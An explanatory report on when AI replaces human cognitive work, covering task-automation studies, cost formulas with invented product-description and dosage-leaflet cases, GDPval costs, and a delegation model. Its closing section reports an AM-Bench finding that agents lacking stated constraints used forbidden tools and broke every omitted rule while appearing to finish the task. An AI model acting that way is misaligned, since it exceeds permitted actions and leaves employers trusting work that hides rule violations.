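# When AI Replaces Human Cognitive Work: Standardized Output, Cheap Checking and Good-Enough Quality

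## What counts as substitution, and which tasks did earlier studies expect machines to take?

Cognitive work is paid work whose main product is information: a translated contract, a diagnosis, a piece of software, a page of advertising copy. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of it, mostly through large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions. Employers may hand all of a worker's tasks to a machine, hand over some of them, or keep the same staff and get more out of them. Replacement should be easiest where the output has a fixed form, checking it is cheap, and buyers accept work that is good enough. It should be hardest where mistakes have serious consequences, nobody has written down the know-how, the law requires a named person to answer for the result, or buyers pay for human authorship.

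Long before language models existed, economists classified work by how easily machines could do it. Their categories still shape the debate, and some of their mistakes show why the conditions above matter.

### A copywriter's week

A task is a unit of work with a definable input and output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. For example, an imaginary copywriter at an online furniture shop works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 of them writing 40 product descriptions, each from a specification sheet. She spends another 8 on emails to customers, 6 on the text of the next seasonal campaign, and 6 in meetings with designers and with the lawyer who vets advertising claims.

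Substitution means that AI does a task that a person was paid to do, so the employer buys less human labor for it. If software turns specification sheets into descriptions and posts them without human help, the shop no longer needs those 20 hours. Partial automation means that AI does part of a task and a person does the rest. For example, the software drafts each description and the copywriter corrects it, which takes her 10 minutes instead of 30. Complementarity means that AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, so demand for it holds or rises. If descriptions become cheaper, the shop may list more furniture, run more campaigns and want more of her time for them. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives self-checkout machines as an example of substitution for cashiers and the autopilot as an example of complementarity with pilots.

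Exposure, a looser notion, is a rating of how far AI could technically do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. The copywriter is highly exposed once software can write a decent product description, even if her shop never buys the software.

### Cheaper output can raise the quantity bought

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) write in *What can machine learning do?* that substitution lowers the demand for labor "for any given level of output". The qualifier matters because output usually changes when its price falls.

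If the copywriter costs the shop $30 an hour, each description costs $15. With partial automation, her time per description drops to 10 minutes and the cost to $5, assuming the software costs next to nothing. She would still work 20 hours a week only if the shop wanted 120 descriptions instead of 40. How many it wants depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in quantity for each one percent change in price. If this elasticity is constant and ε is its size, ignoring the minus sign, cutting the price to one third multiplies the quantity by 3^ε. Since each description takes a third of the time, hours of work change by a factor of 3^(ε−1).

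- With ε = 0.5, the shop buys about 69 descriptions and her hours on them fall from 20 to 11.5.
- With ε = 1, it buys 120 and her hours stay at 20.
- With ε = 1.5, it buys about 208 and her hours rise to nearly 35.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also set the threshold at −1. When the price elasticity of demand is more negative than that, a fall in price raises total spending. Their example is air travel, where prices fell after 1903 while spending and employment in the industry grew.

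If the software needs no human minutes, extra demand for descriptions adds no human work in writing them. It creates work for people only through other tasks, such as the campaigns that a bigger catalogue calls for. The effect of extra demand on human work therefore depends heavily on whether automation is partial or full. Customers may also spend what they save on something else, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count that shift toward other sectors, along with entirely new occupations, among the ways employment can recover.

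Wages don't always rise and fall with employment. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that pay tends to rise when technology takes over the tasks that need little expertise and increases demand for specialists, but tends to fall when technology makes expert skills available to many more people, even as the number employed grows. A copywriter's pay would therefore tend to do better with software that writes the dull descriptions than with software that lets any shop assistant write a passable campaign.

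### Routine and non-routine tasks

Most later work builds on the scheme in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). It classifies tasks as routine or nonroutine and as manual or cognitive, which gives four categories. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Prediction: substantial substitution | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Prediction: strong complementarity |
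| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: substantial substitution | Janitorial work, truck driving. Prediction: little effect either way |

A task belongs in the right-hand column when nobody can write out its rules. Autor and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words, while codified knowledge has been written down so that others can teach or copy it. A programmer in 2003 needed codified knowledge, because a computer then did only what its instructions spelled out.

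In their model, output is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labor, L_N is non-routine labor, C is computer capital and β is between 0 and 1. Because routine labor and computer capital are added together, one unit of computer capital exactly replaces one unit of routine labor, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing. When that price falls, firms buy more computers and L_R + C grows. This raises the value of one more unit of non-routine labor, which is β × ((L_R + C)/L_N)^(1−β). Cheaper computers therefore lower pay for routine work, raise pay for non-routine work, and give workers a reason to move from routine to non-routine work.

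To test this, Autor and colleagues matched US government job descriptions to census and survey employment data from 1960 to 1998. They measured each kind of task in percentiles of its 1960 distribution, so every average starts at 50. By 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell to 44.4, while the average for non-routine analytic tasks rose to 58.7 and the average for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, rose to 62.2. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and they were small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The model accounts for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated labor from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name, which is a good reason to look at tasks before job titles.

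The study is strong evidence about the computers of its period, but it could not show how long the boundary would stay where it was. The study acknowledges this limit in a footnote, which describes neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as still under development and as having played little part so far.

### The risk of computerization

Ten years later, pattern recognition played a large part in automation. Frey and Osborne (2017), in *The Future of Employment*, which first circulated in 2013, kept the production function of Autor and colleagues but changed which tasks machines could do in it. They argued that, given enough data, machines could take over almost any task that did not involve one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation in cluttered places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

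They then used this to estimate a probability of computerization for each of 702 US occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, using 1 for fully automatable and 0 for not. Nine variables from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, represented the bottlenecks. These included finger dexterity, originality, negotiation, and assisting and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the nine variables, then used it to calculate the probability for every occupation. They called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. This put 47% of US employment in the high-risk group, 19% in the middle and 33% in the low-risk group.

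The 47% figure became famous, usually without its conditions. Frey and Osborne meant jobs that were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would be lost. They left out wages, the price of capital, regulation and public resistance. Their classifier scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it was tested against the researchers' own hand labels for occupations held back from training. The score therefore shows that their judgments were consistent with one another, not that they were right. The classifier also did not always match the labels. It gave waiters and waitresses a 0.94 probability of being automatable, although the researchers had labelled them as not automatable.

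A whole occupation is also a coarse unit for measuring substitution. Frey and Osborne say that their figures don't capture cases where a machine takes some tasks and frees a worker's time for others, as happens to the copywriter under partial automation.

### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell returned to tasks in a 2017 paper on machine learning, in which a program improves at a task through examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This avoids Polanyi's problem, because nobody has to explain how to recognize a face if a computer can work it out from a million labelled photographs. A task's suitability then depends on whether it offers something to learn from, and they proposed eight criteria for judging that. Four of them come close to the conditions for substitution examined in this report.

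| Criterion for a suitable task | Reason given in 2017 | Condition it anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined inputs and outputs** | The system learns to predict one from the other | Standardized output |
| Large digital data sets of input–output pairs | More examples bring more accuracy | |
| **Clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics** | A gold standard defines success | Low checking cost |
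| No long chains of reasoning that rest on background knowledge or common sense | Systems learn associations well and plan badly | |
| **No need for a detailed explanation of the decision** | Neural networks cannot easily show their reasons | Human sign-off |
| **Tolerance for error** | Statistical systems almost never reach 100% accuracy | Low error cost, good-enough output |
| A pattern that does not change quickly | Old training data stops matching new cases | |
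| No special dexterity or mobility | Robots are still clumsy | |

In the right-hand column, standardized output means work that has a fixed form and stated requirements, and that people produce many times with little variation. Checking cost is the time and money needed to find out whether output is right. Error cost is the loss from a mistake that nobody catches, whoever bears it. Good-enough output is below the best human standard, but people will still buy it at its price. Human sign-off is approval by a named person who is responsible for the result, and that person will usually want reasons.

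The match is loose in places, especially for feedback. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had training in mind. Their example is a program that learns to spot skin cancer from images, with later biopsy results as the standard of truth. A clinic using the program has to assess a patient's mole before any biopsy has been done, so feedback that was plentiful during training may be hard to get when someone relies on the system.

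The criteria led to predictions that a routine/non-routine scheme would have missed. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought parts of sales were a good fit for machines, because transcripts of online chats show which answers lead to a purchase. They also expected machines to take over some creative work, wherever a computer can test the result against a clear goal, and they cite a heat exchanger that design software produced to meet requirements for weight, strength and cooling.

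In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) turned the criteria into 23 statements. Workers on a crowdsourcing site rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale for 2,069 work activities, which the researchers linked to 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations. Task scores ranged from 2.38 to 4.48. Occupation scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.11 against 0.31 for tasks, because nearly every occupation mixes tasks that are suitable for machine learning with tasks that are not.

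Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms would gain more from redesigning jobs than from trying to automate them whole. When one person does both the descriptions and the campaigns, writing descriptions leaves less time for campaigns. A shop that gives all the descriptions to software and all the campaigns to one copywriter may get more done, possibly with fewer copywriters. However, machines learn best where performance is easy to measure, so the remaining workers tend to be left with tasks where it is hard to tell how well they are doing.

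Massage therapists predictably ranked last, but morticians and funeral directors ranked surprisingly close to the top, at 3.89. That score may be fair for their paperwork, but it doesn't measure whether a grieving family would accept a machine doing the work.

### Exposure to language models

Language models required a new way to rate tasks, and the usual one comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). As Schaal (2025) describes in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, human annotators and GPT-4 separately rated more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks. The preferred measure is whether adopting GPT-4 could cut the time a task takes by half. By this measure, AI would affect the work of about 80% of the US workforce, and about 19% of workers would see an impact on at least half of their tasks.

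Having a language model rate what language models can do sounds circular, so researchers have tried to check the ratings. Human and machine ratings were surprisingly similar. Schaal scored the same tasks with a very different prompt, based on theoretical reasons why a task should be hard or easy for AI, and his results correlated at 0.72 with the earlier ones. This agreement shows that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate. Usage data is a better test, and the exposure ratings correlate above 0.7 with what people do with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The ratings therefore seem to be a decent guide to where people use AI, but they don't show whether anyone loses work as a result.

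### One insurance claim under four schemes

Applying all four schemes to the same task shows how they differ. An insurance adjuster, for example, has to write a one-page summary of a car accident file for the colleague who decides on payment. The file contains the driver's account, photographs, a police report, a repair estimate and the policy.

| Scheme | What it rates | Result for the summary |
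|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Tasks | Non-routine cognitive, so computers help the adjuster and do not replace her |
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations | 0.98 for claims adjusters, 0.98 for claims clerks |
| Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | Tasks | Meets six of eight criteria; feedback and tolerance for error are doubtful |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Exposed, if a machine draft halves her time |

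Only the two figures of 0.98 are published scores. The other entries come from applying each scheme's rules to an invented case, and someone else might apply them a little differently.

Under the 2003 scheme, copying the policy number and the date into a form is routine, but condensing a rambling witness statement follows no rules that anyone could program and is closest to legal writing. Frey and Osborne rate the adjuster's job as a whole, not the summary separately, and place it among the most automatable in the economy.

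The machine-learning criteria are the most informative, and summarizing a claim file meets most of them. The input and output are clear, insurers hold years of old files with summaries attached, the reasoning is short, the form changes slowly and the task needs no physical skill. The summary hardly needs an explanation, since a reader in doubt can check the file. Feedback is harder, because two good summaries of one claim can differ in every sentence. Tolerance for errors depends on the detail, since a wrong paint color harms nobody, but leaving out the clause that excludes commercial use could cost the insurer the whole payment.

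The exposure test depends only on time saved. If the adjuster used to need 40 minutes, and now needs 5 to get a draft and 10 to skim it against the file, the task is exposed. If she rereads every document to be sure nothing is missing, she may save very little time.

### What the schemes missed

Earlier studies were most wrong about non-routine cognitive work. Autor and colleagues expected computers to complement it, and Frey and Osborne expected creative and social intelligence to remain bottlenecks to automation for decades. Language models now do much of this work. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) collects some of the evidence against these bottlenecks. In one experiment, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, as at least as funny as jokes by humans. On tests of emotional intelligence, several models averaged 82% against 56% for people, though answering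 a written test is quite different from calming an angry customer. Spotify says most of its developers no longer need to write code and only review what AI has written.

The clearest reversal is for writers and authors. Frey and Osborne gave them a 3.8% probability of computerization, but Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), who used 200,000 Copilot conversations to rate occupations, placed them among the 40 to which AI applies most. Schaal finds no positive relationship between his ratings and those made before language models, so the pattern extends beyond writers.

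Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's predictions were more accurate, because they had seen that machines could learn from examples to do tasks that explicit rules couldn't capture. But one of their criteria no longer holds up well. They doubted that machines could manage long chains of reasoning that draw on a lot of background knowledge, yet machines now write software, which requires this kind of reasoning.

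The other failure, which better models won't fix, is that all these ratings measure only what is technically possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring sheet is "silent on the economic, organizational, legal, cultural, and societal factors" in adoption. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the same criticism of exposure measures in general, which capture whether a task could be automated but ignore most of what determines whether and how fast it will be. In the insurance case, the exposure rating doesn't depend on how many lines the adjuster must check, whether the law holds her responsible for the decision, whether customers care, or how the software's cost compares with her wage.

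Several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on exposure, a measure of possible AI use, but low on current use, according to an analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Different measures of exposure also give different results, so a study's findings about employment can depend on which one it uses. Highly exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways too, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. Job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and some economists blame rising interest rates. Payroll records for young workers give more reason to suspect AI, but they are mainly evidence about the value of experience.

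### How the forecasts fared

Frey and Osborne's forecast is now old enough to check, at least in part. Broady and colleagues compared its risk scores with changes in US employment and wages from 2019 to 2024.

| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in annual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 and above) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
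| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Low-risk occupations grew while the others shrank, so the scores had some predictive value. The high-risk group did not shrink more than the moderate one, partly because the averages count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Fashion and other models, with a score of 0.98, grew by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average is about −6%, level with the moderate group. Wages rose by similar amounts in every group, and if anything most where the risk was highest.

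This is weak evidence for or against a forecast about 702 occupations. The 70 in the comparison come from the two ends of the Copilot ranking, the 40 occupations where AI applies most and the 40 where it applies least, so the large middle is missing. The period includes the pandemic and ends only two years after ChatGPT appeared. Broady and colleagues present the figures as descriptive and do not claim that automation caused them. They also compared employment by Copilot score. Employment in the occupations where AI applied most grew by about 4% over the five years, despite a slight dip in 2024, while employment in those where it applied least ended a little below its starting point.

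Individual occupations are more instructive than the averages. Employment fell 51% among telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne had ranked as the most automatable workers, and 47% among switchboard operators. It fell only 7% among customer service representatives and 9% among interpreters and translators. Employment of writers and authors rose 4% and that of editors fell 1%, but the underlying survey excludes the self-employed, and many writers are freelancers. Over the same five years, employment fell by a third among proofreaders and rose 9% among technical writers, although Frey and Osborne had given the two occupations almost the same score, 0.84 and 0.89.

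## When is it cheaper to hand a task to AI than to a person?

Exposure ratings leave out what it costs an employer to rely on AI. The software is often a small part of that cost. The employer may also have to pay someone to read the output, has to pay someone to redo the pieces that are wrong, and loses money on any mistake that gets through.

### The comparison in words and symbols

If a person does the task, the employer pays for the labor and bears the loss from that person's mistakes:

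Human route = labor cost + (human chance of error × error cost)

If AI does the task and a person checks the result, the cost has four parts:

AI route = AI cost + checking cost + (chance of error × share caught × cost of redoing) + (chance of error × share missed × error cost)

The employer pays the first two costs every time. The other two arise only when AI makes a mistake. If the checker catches it, a person redoes the piece; otherwise, the employer or a customer bears the error cost. For simplicity, we assume that redone work is always correct and costs as much as doing the task from scratch.

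In symbols, let w be the labor cost, h the human chance of error and L the error cost. For AI, let a be its cost, e its chance of error, k the cost of a check and c the share of errors that checks catch. The employer has three options:

- Person: w + hL
- Checked AI: a + k + ecw + e(1 − c)L
- Unchecked AI: a + eL

Comparing the last two shows that a check is worth its cost when k < ec(L − w). The employer pays k on every piece, but a check helps only when AI has made a mistake and the checker spots it, which has probability ec. The employer then avoids the loss L but pays w for new work, so it saves L − w.

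### Two invented cases

In two invented cases, a person charges $20 and is right 99% of the time, while AI costs $0.10 and is right 90% of the time. Checks catch 80% of AI's errors. The first case is a product description for an online shop, and the second is a drug company's leaflet telling patients how much of a medicine to take.

| | Product description | Dosage leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $1 | $12 |
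| Cost of a missed error | $5 | $10,000 |
| Person | 20 + 0.05 = **$20.05** | 20 + 100 = **$120** |
| Checked AI | 0.10 + 1 + 1.60 + 0.10 = **$2.80** | 0.10 + 12 + 1.60 + 200 = **$213.70** |
| Unchecked AI | 0.10 + 0.50 = **$0.60** | 0.10 + 1,000 = **$1,000.10** |

The shop should use AI for the description and check nothing. Even a free check wouldn't save money, because the shop would spend $20 on new work to avoid a $5 loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats affordable checking as a requirement for any automated task, but a task with mistakes this cheap doesn't need it.

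The description example also shows that the formula breaks down when mistakes are common. A loss of $5 is plausible for an occasional mistake, but the loss per mistake may be much larger in a shop full of false descriptions, which would soon have no customers. With the loss fixed at $5, software that got every description wrong would cost $5.10 per description and still appear cheaper than the person.

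The leaflet is cheaper to give to a person, at $120 compared with $213.70 for checked AI. Mistakes account for $100 of the human cost and $200 of the AI cost. The company would gain from checking AI's leaflets at any price up to $798, but checks miss a fifth of AI's errors, so 2% of the checked leaflets reach patients with a mistake, compared with 1% when a person writes them.

Checked AI becomes cheaper than the person once it is right about 94.6% of the time. About 1.07% of leaflets then go out wrong, almost the same as with the human writer. Unchecked AI has to be right 98.8% of the time. In general, unchecked AI is cheaper when its error rate e is less than h + (w − a)/L, where h is the person's error rate, w − a is the labor saving and L is the loss from an error. With $10,000 at stake, a saving of $19.90 lets AI be only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the person.

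At 98.8% accuracy, though, the company should still check the leaflets, because each costs about $36 with checking and $120 without. Checking stops saving money only above 99.85% accuracy. AI therefore writes the leaflets and people check them over a wide range of accuracy. At the low end of that range, the company buys about $13 of human labor per leaflet, down from $20, so even partial automation replaces about a third of the paid work.

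### Which term each condition moves

If AI stays at 90% accuracy and a check costs $12, unchecked AI is the cheapest option when a missed error costs less than $170. Checked AI is cheapest between $170 and $630, and a person is cheapest above $630. The conditions for substitution shift these boundaries by changing particular terms in the cost comparison.

| Condition | Terms it moves | Example from the invented cases |
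|---|---|---|
| Standardized output | Lowers e, and lowers a by spreading set-up costs | If AI's accuracy on leaflets rises from 90% to 95%, checked AI drops from $213.70 to $112.90 and wins |
| Cheap checking | Lowers k, often raises c | At $1 a check instead of $12, checked AI is cheapest for error costs from $32.50 to $1,730 |
| Good-enough output | Lowers L, and lowers e because fewer flaws count as errors | If a missed error in a leaflet cost only $100, unchecked AI would cost $10.10 and a person $21 |
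| Costly mistakes | Raise L | At $10,000 per missed error, one extra percentage point of missed errors costs $100 a leaflet |
| Tacit knowledge | Raises e and k, lowers c | If checks caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, AI would need 97.3% accuracy to take over the leaflet |
| Human sign-off | Makes k compulsory and rules out unchecked AI | A $1 check on each description raises the cost from $0.60 to $2.80, and AI still wins |
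| Provenance premium | Adds lost revenue to the AI route | Buyers would have to pay at least $19.45 extra for a human description |

The terms interact, so a condition can matter a lot for one task and little for another. A legal duty to check descriptions would more than quadruple the cost of using AI, but AI would still replace the writer. The same duty would change nothing for the leaflet at present, because a person already writes it. The accuracy figures also don't show that the last few points of accuracy can be the most expensive to reach.

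### The same calculation with measured costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, made a similar comparison using measured times and wages. Its 220 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, and other experts in each field compared AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The average task took a person 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing AI's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

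In the basic scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't better than a professional's work. The expected cost is the price of the model, plus the cost of the review, plus the $361 cost of doing the task by hand multiplied by the chance that the expert has to do so. In a second scenario, the expert keeps asking the model to try again and reviews each attempt. The table shows how many times cheaper each approach is than a person working alone, so a figure below 1 means AI raises the cost.

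| Model | Wins against the professional | Ignoring review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Review and rework reduce GPT-5's cost advantage over a person from 474 times to 1.18 times. A single try saves money only if the model wins at least about 24% of the time, which is roughly the cost of review divided by the cost of the human work. The price of the model hardly matters. GPT-4o was far cheaper to run than GPT-5, but using it cost more than doing the work without AI.

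Those models are now old. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the newer model wins or ties on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. If a tie counts as usable work and the other costs stay the same, a single try becomes about 2.6 times cheaper than a person. Patwardhan and colleagues counted only wins, so this figure isn't directly comparable with theirs. But even a model that won every time would be only about 4.2 times cheaper if each result still needed $86 of an expert's time to review. Once a model is this good, the largest savings come from shortening or skipping the review.

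The benchmark's cost figures are biased in both directions. They make AI look too expensive where buyers accept good-enough output, because they treat work as useless if it loses to a professional's, although experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". They also ignore the cost of reviewing human work and the chance that it is bad. But they make AI look too cheap by leaving out the cost of errors. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work, or at most 1.8% of all its work, catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed a fifth of those cases, as in the invented examples, a loss of about $15,000 per missed case would cancel GPT-5's average saving of $54 per task.

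### When the worker decides

So far the employer has chosen between the routes. In many offices the person at the desk chooses, and she cares about her own effort and her own losses. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyze that choice mathematically. Their worker picks two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability that she delegates the task to AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking the result. If she finds an error, she does the task herself. The chance that the work turns out right is

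(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

where p_w is her own success rate, p_a is AI's, and φ(s) is the probability that checking with effort s reveals an error. The first term covers work she does by hand, the second covers AI getting it right, and the third covers AI getting it wrong before she catches and fixes the mistake. Redone work can fail here too, unlike in the simpler formula above. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less, and skilled checkers catch more with the same effort.

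The worker gains from success, loses from failure and dislikes effort, whether she spends it doing, checking or redoing the work. The employer has more at stake in the outcome but bears only part of the burden of her effort. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and AI 65%. In arbitrary units, she gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the burden of her effort.

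Consider a worker who is so bad at spotting AI's errors that checking isn't worth her while. Success is worth 14 points more to her than failure, and delegating lowers her chance of success by 10 percentage points, so it lowers her expected payoff by 1.4 points. Delegating also saves her the effort of doing the task. She works by hand if avoiding that effort is worth 1.3 points to her, but delegates everything if it is worth 1.5.

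Her payoff is a straight line in d, so she delegates either every task or none. If she gains a little from delegating one task in ten, she gains ten times as much from delegating all ten. A small change in her skill, or in AI's, can therefore switch her from never delegating to always delegating.

The same switch leaves the worker 0.1 better off and the employer 2.15 worse off. The employer loses 2.6 from the 10-percentage-point difference and recovers only 0.45 through the worker's saved effort. The following examples apply the paper's formulas to different workers.

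| Effort of doing the task by hand | Skill at checking (0 to 1) | AI's success rate | Worker's best choice | Value to employer without AI | Value to employer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.10 | 65% | Manual work | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 65% | Unchecked delegation | 7.05 | 4.90 |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 65% | Checked delegation | 7.11 | 6.06 |
| 1.3 | 0.80 | 65% | Checked delegation | 7.11 | 8.40 |
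| 1.0 | 0.10 | 65% | Manual work | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 70% | Unchecked delegation | 7.20 | 6.20 |

The worker in the third row differs from the first only in being a better checker, yet her employer is worse off. Once her checking skill passes about 0.23, she abruptly switches from working by hand to delegating everything, and puts about half of the maximum effort into checking. She catches about a fifth of AI's errors, which is enough to make delegation worthwhile for her, but the work is now right 70% of the time instead of 75%. Her employer gains too only when her skill is above about 0.38.

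In the last two rows, the worker stays the same and the AI improves from 65% to 70%. At 65% she doesn't trust it enough to delegate, but at 70% she delegates without checking, and the employer loses a full point. Buying better software can therefore lower the quality of the work, even when the worker knows exactly how good the software is.

This result holds only when AI is less accurate than the worker. Once AI is at least as accurate as she is, the employer also benefits when she delegates without checking, though the employer would still like her to check more than she does. For tasks where current models match professionals, the danger is now that workers check too little, rather than that they delegate too much.

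The abruptness depends more on the model's assumptions than the conflict of interest does. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which delegation gets harder to manage as a worker does more of it. With the added difficulty they assumed, the worker in the second row would delegate half of the time, and her employer's loss would halve. The conflict remained in all their variants. It got worse when workers overestimated AI or had too little time to do the task by hand, and it eased when the employer could observe checking and pay for it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a related model of how employers pay workers who use AI, finds that a small checking cost leaves the worker's best share of the proceeds unchanged, but a large enough one makes the AI not worth using for the employer.

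The evidence behind the model is thin. Huang and colleagues offer only an illustration of how to use it, based on one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician was right on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI's help, while AI alone was right on 36.8%. By the researchers' formula, the clinician caught only about 9% of AI's errors and would do better to work without it. The clinician also took longer with AI than without it, and the researchers had to subtract an estimate of the time spent on data entry to make the figures fit. They also dropped cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, which the model cannot represent.

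### Set-up costs, learning and blame

The invented cases leave out the cost of choosing the software, connecting it to the company's files and testing it. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) include this kind of cost in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* by dividing the one-time expense of training a system by the number of times an organization deploys it. If the shop spends $10,000 on setup and saves $19.45 per description, it breaks even after 515 descriptions. That takes 13 weeks for a shop that lists 40 products a week, but almost 13 years for one that lists 40 a year.

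Their rule is to give a task to AI if its cost plus its risk is lower than a person's. Like Huang and colleagues, they find all-or-nothing switches, because total cost is again a straight line in the share of work that AI does. The rule is little more than a definition of minimizing cost. Their breakdown of AI's risk is more useful. It separates unreliable output, legal exposure and damage to reputation, which a hospital and a clothing shop would weigh very differently. But their model takes those risks as given and leaves out what a firm could spend on monitoring to reduce them. Their result that a firm never goes back to people after switching to AI assumes that AI only gets cheaper and that switching costs almost nothing.

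Looking at one task at a time can also exaggerate the time needed for checking. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm can let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last result. Suppose a job has three steps, AI succeeds at each 90% of the time, and a check takes five minutes. If a worker checks each step and retries until it is right, she spends almost 17 minutes on checking. If she checks only the end result and reruns the whole chain when it fails, she spends about 7. If AI succeeds at each step only 50% of the time, checking only the end result takes 40 minutes, while checking each step takes 30.

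Learning is harder to include, and it could change the comparison in either direction. People who work with AI every day may write better instructions and review faster, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. But people who no longer write leaflets may get worse at spotting errors in them. Huang and colleagues hold checking skill fixed and name both learning and the loss of skills as gaps in their model. A drug company that switched to checked AI at 95% accuracy would at first find it cheaper than a person. But if the share of errors its checkers caught then fell from 80% to 60%, each leaflet would cost about $213, well above the $120 for a person.

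Fear of blame matters when a worker or manager expects more trouble over an AI's mistake than over her own. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker loses the same amount from a failure whether she or the AI caused it. If the worker in the second row of the table lost just 0.3 more when the AI failed, she would go back to working by hand, and her employer would recover the whole 2.15. But in the product description case, fear of blame wastes money. A manager who treats a $5 AI mistake as if it cost $50 will have someone check every description, and the shop will pay $2.80 for each one instead of $0.60.

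## Why does standardized output make substitution easier?

Standardized output lowers AI's chance of error and its cost per piece, both of which count in the cost comparison. The furniture shop, for example, can state exactly what it wants in a product description, such as 80 words covering dimensions, material and care. It has hundreds of old descriptions for software to learn from. It needs 40 new ones a week, so the set-up cost per description is small. The specification sheet contains everything the writer needs, so software doesn't need to know what the designers said in last month's meeting.

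The seasonal campaign's text has almost none of these advantages, which are complete requirements, past examples, many repetitions and easy separation from other work. But a task can have some of them without the rest.

### Standardized and routine

Work can have standardized output without being routine, because "routine" describes how a worker gets to a result and "standardized" describes the result itself. A sonnet has 14 lines, a set meter and a rhyme scheme, but nobody can write down rules for producing a good one. A summary of a court judgment also has a standard form, with the facts, the legal question, the decision and the reasons. Deciding which facts matter still follows no explicit procedure.

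| | Standardized output | Output that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Monthly payslips | The tax due on one unusual estate |
| Non-routine | Summaries of court judgments, product descriptions | The idea for an advertising campaign |

Unlike the software of 2003, language models can do tasks in both rows. But standardization is a matter of degree. Sonnets have a fixed form, but readers want every one to be different, so they are harder to mass-produce than legal summaries, which have "little variation."

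### What happens when a request leaves something out

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much complete instructions matter to agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps using software tools. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) were ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for the exact number of lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. A run succeeded only if the agent produced the result originally intended and broke none of the original rules.

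Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions. The last column shows their estimated success rate with incomplete instructions if they had received answers to the questions they asked.

| Incomplete part | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing | Missing, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

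Agents that weren't told the constraints finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule left out of their instructions. The researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, and a new employee might have used them too. Employers should still worry about this, because the work looks finished.

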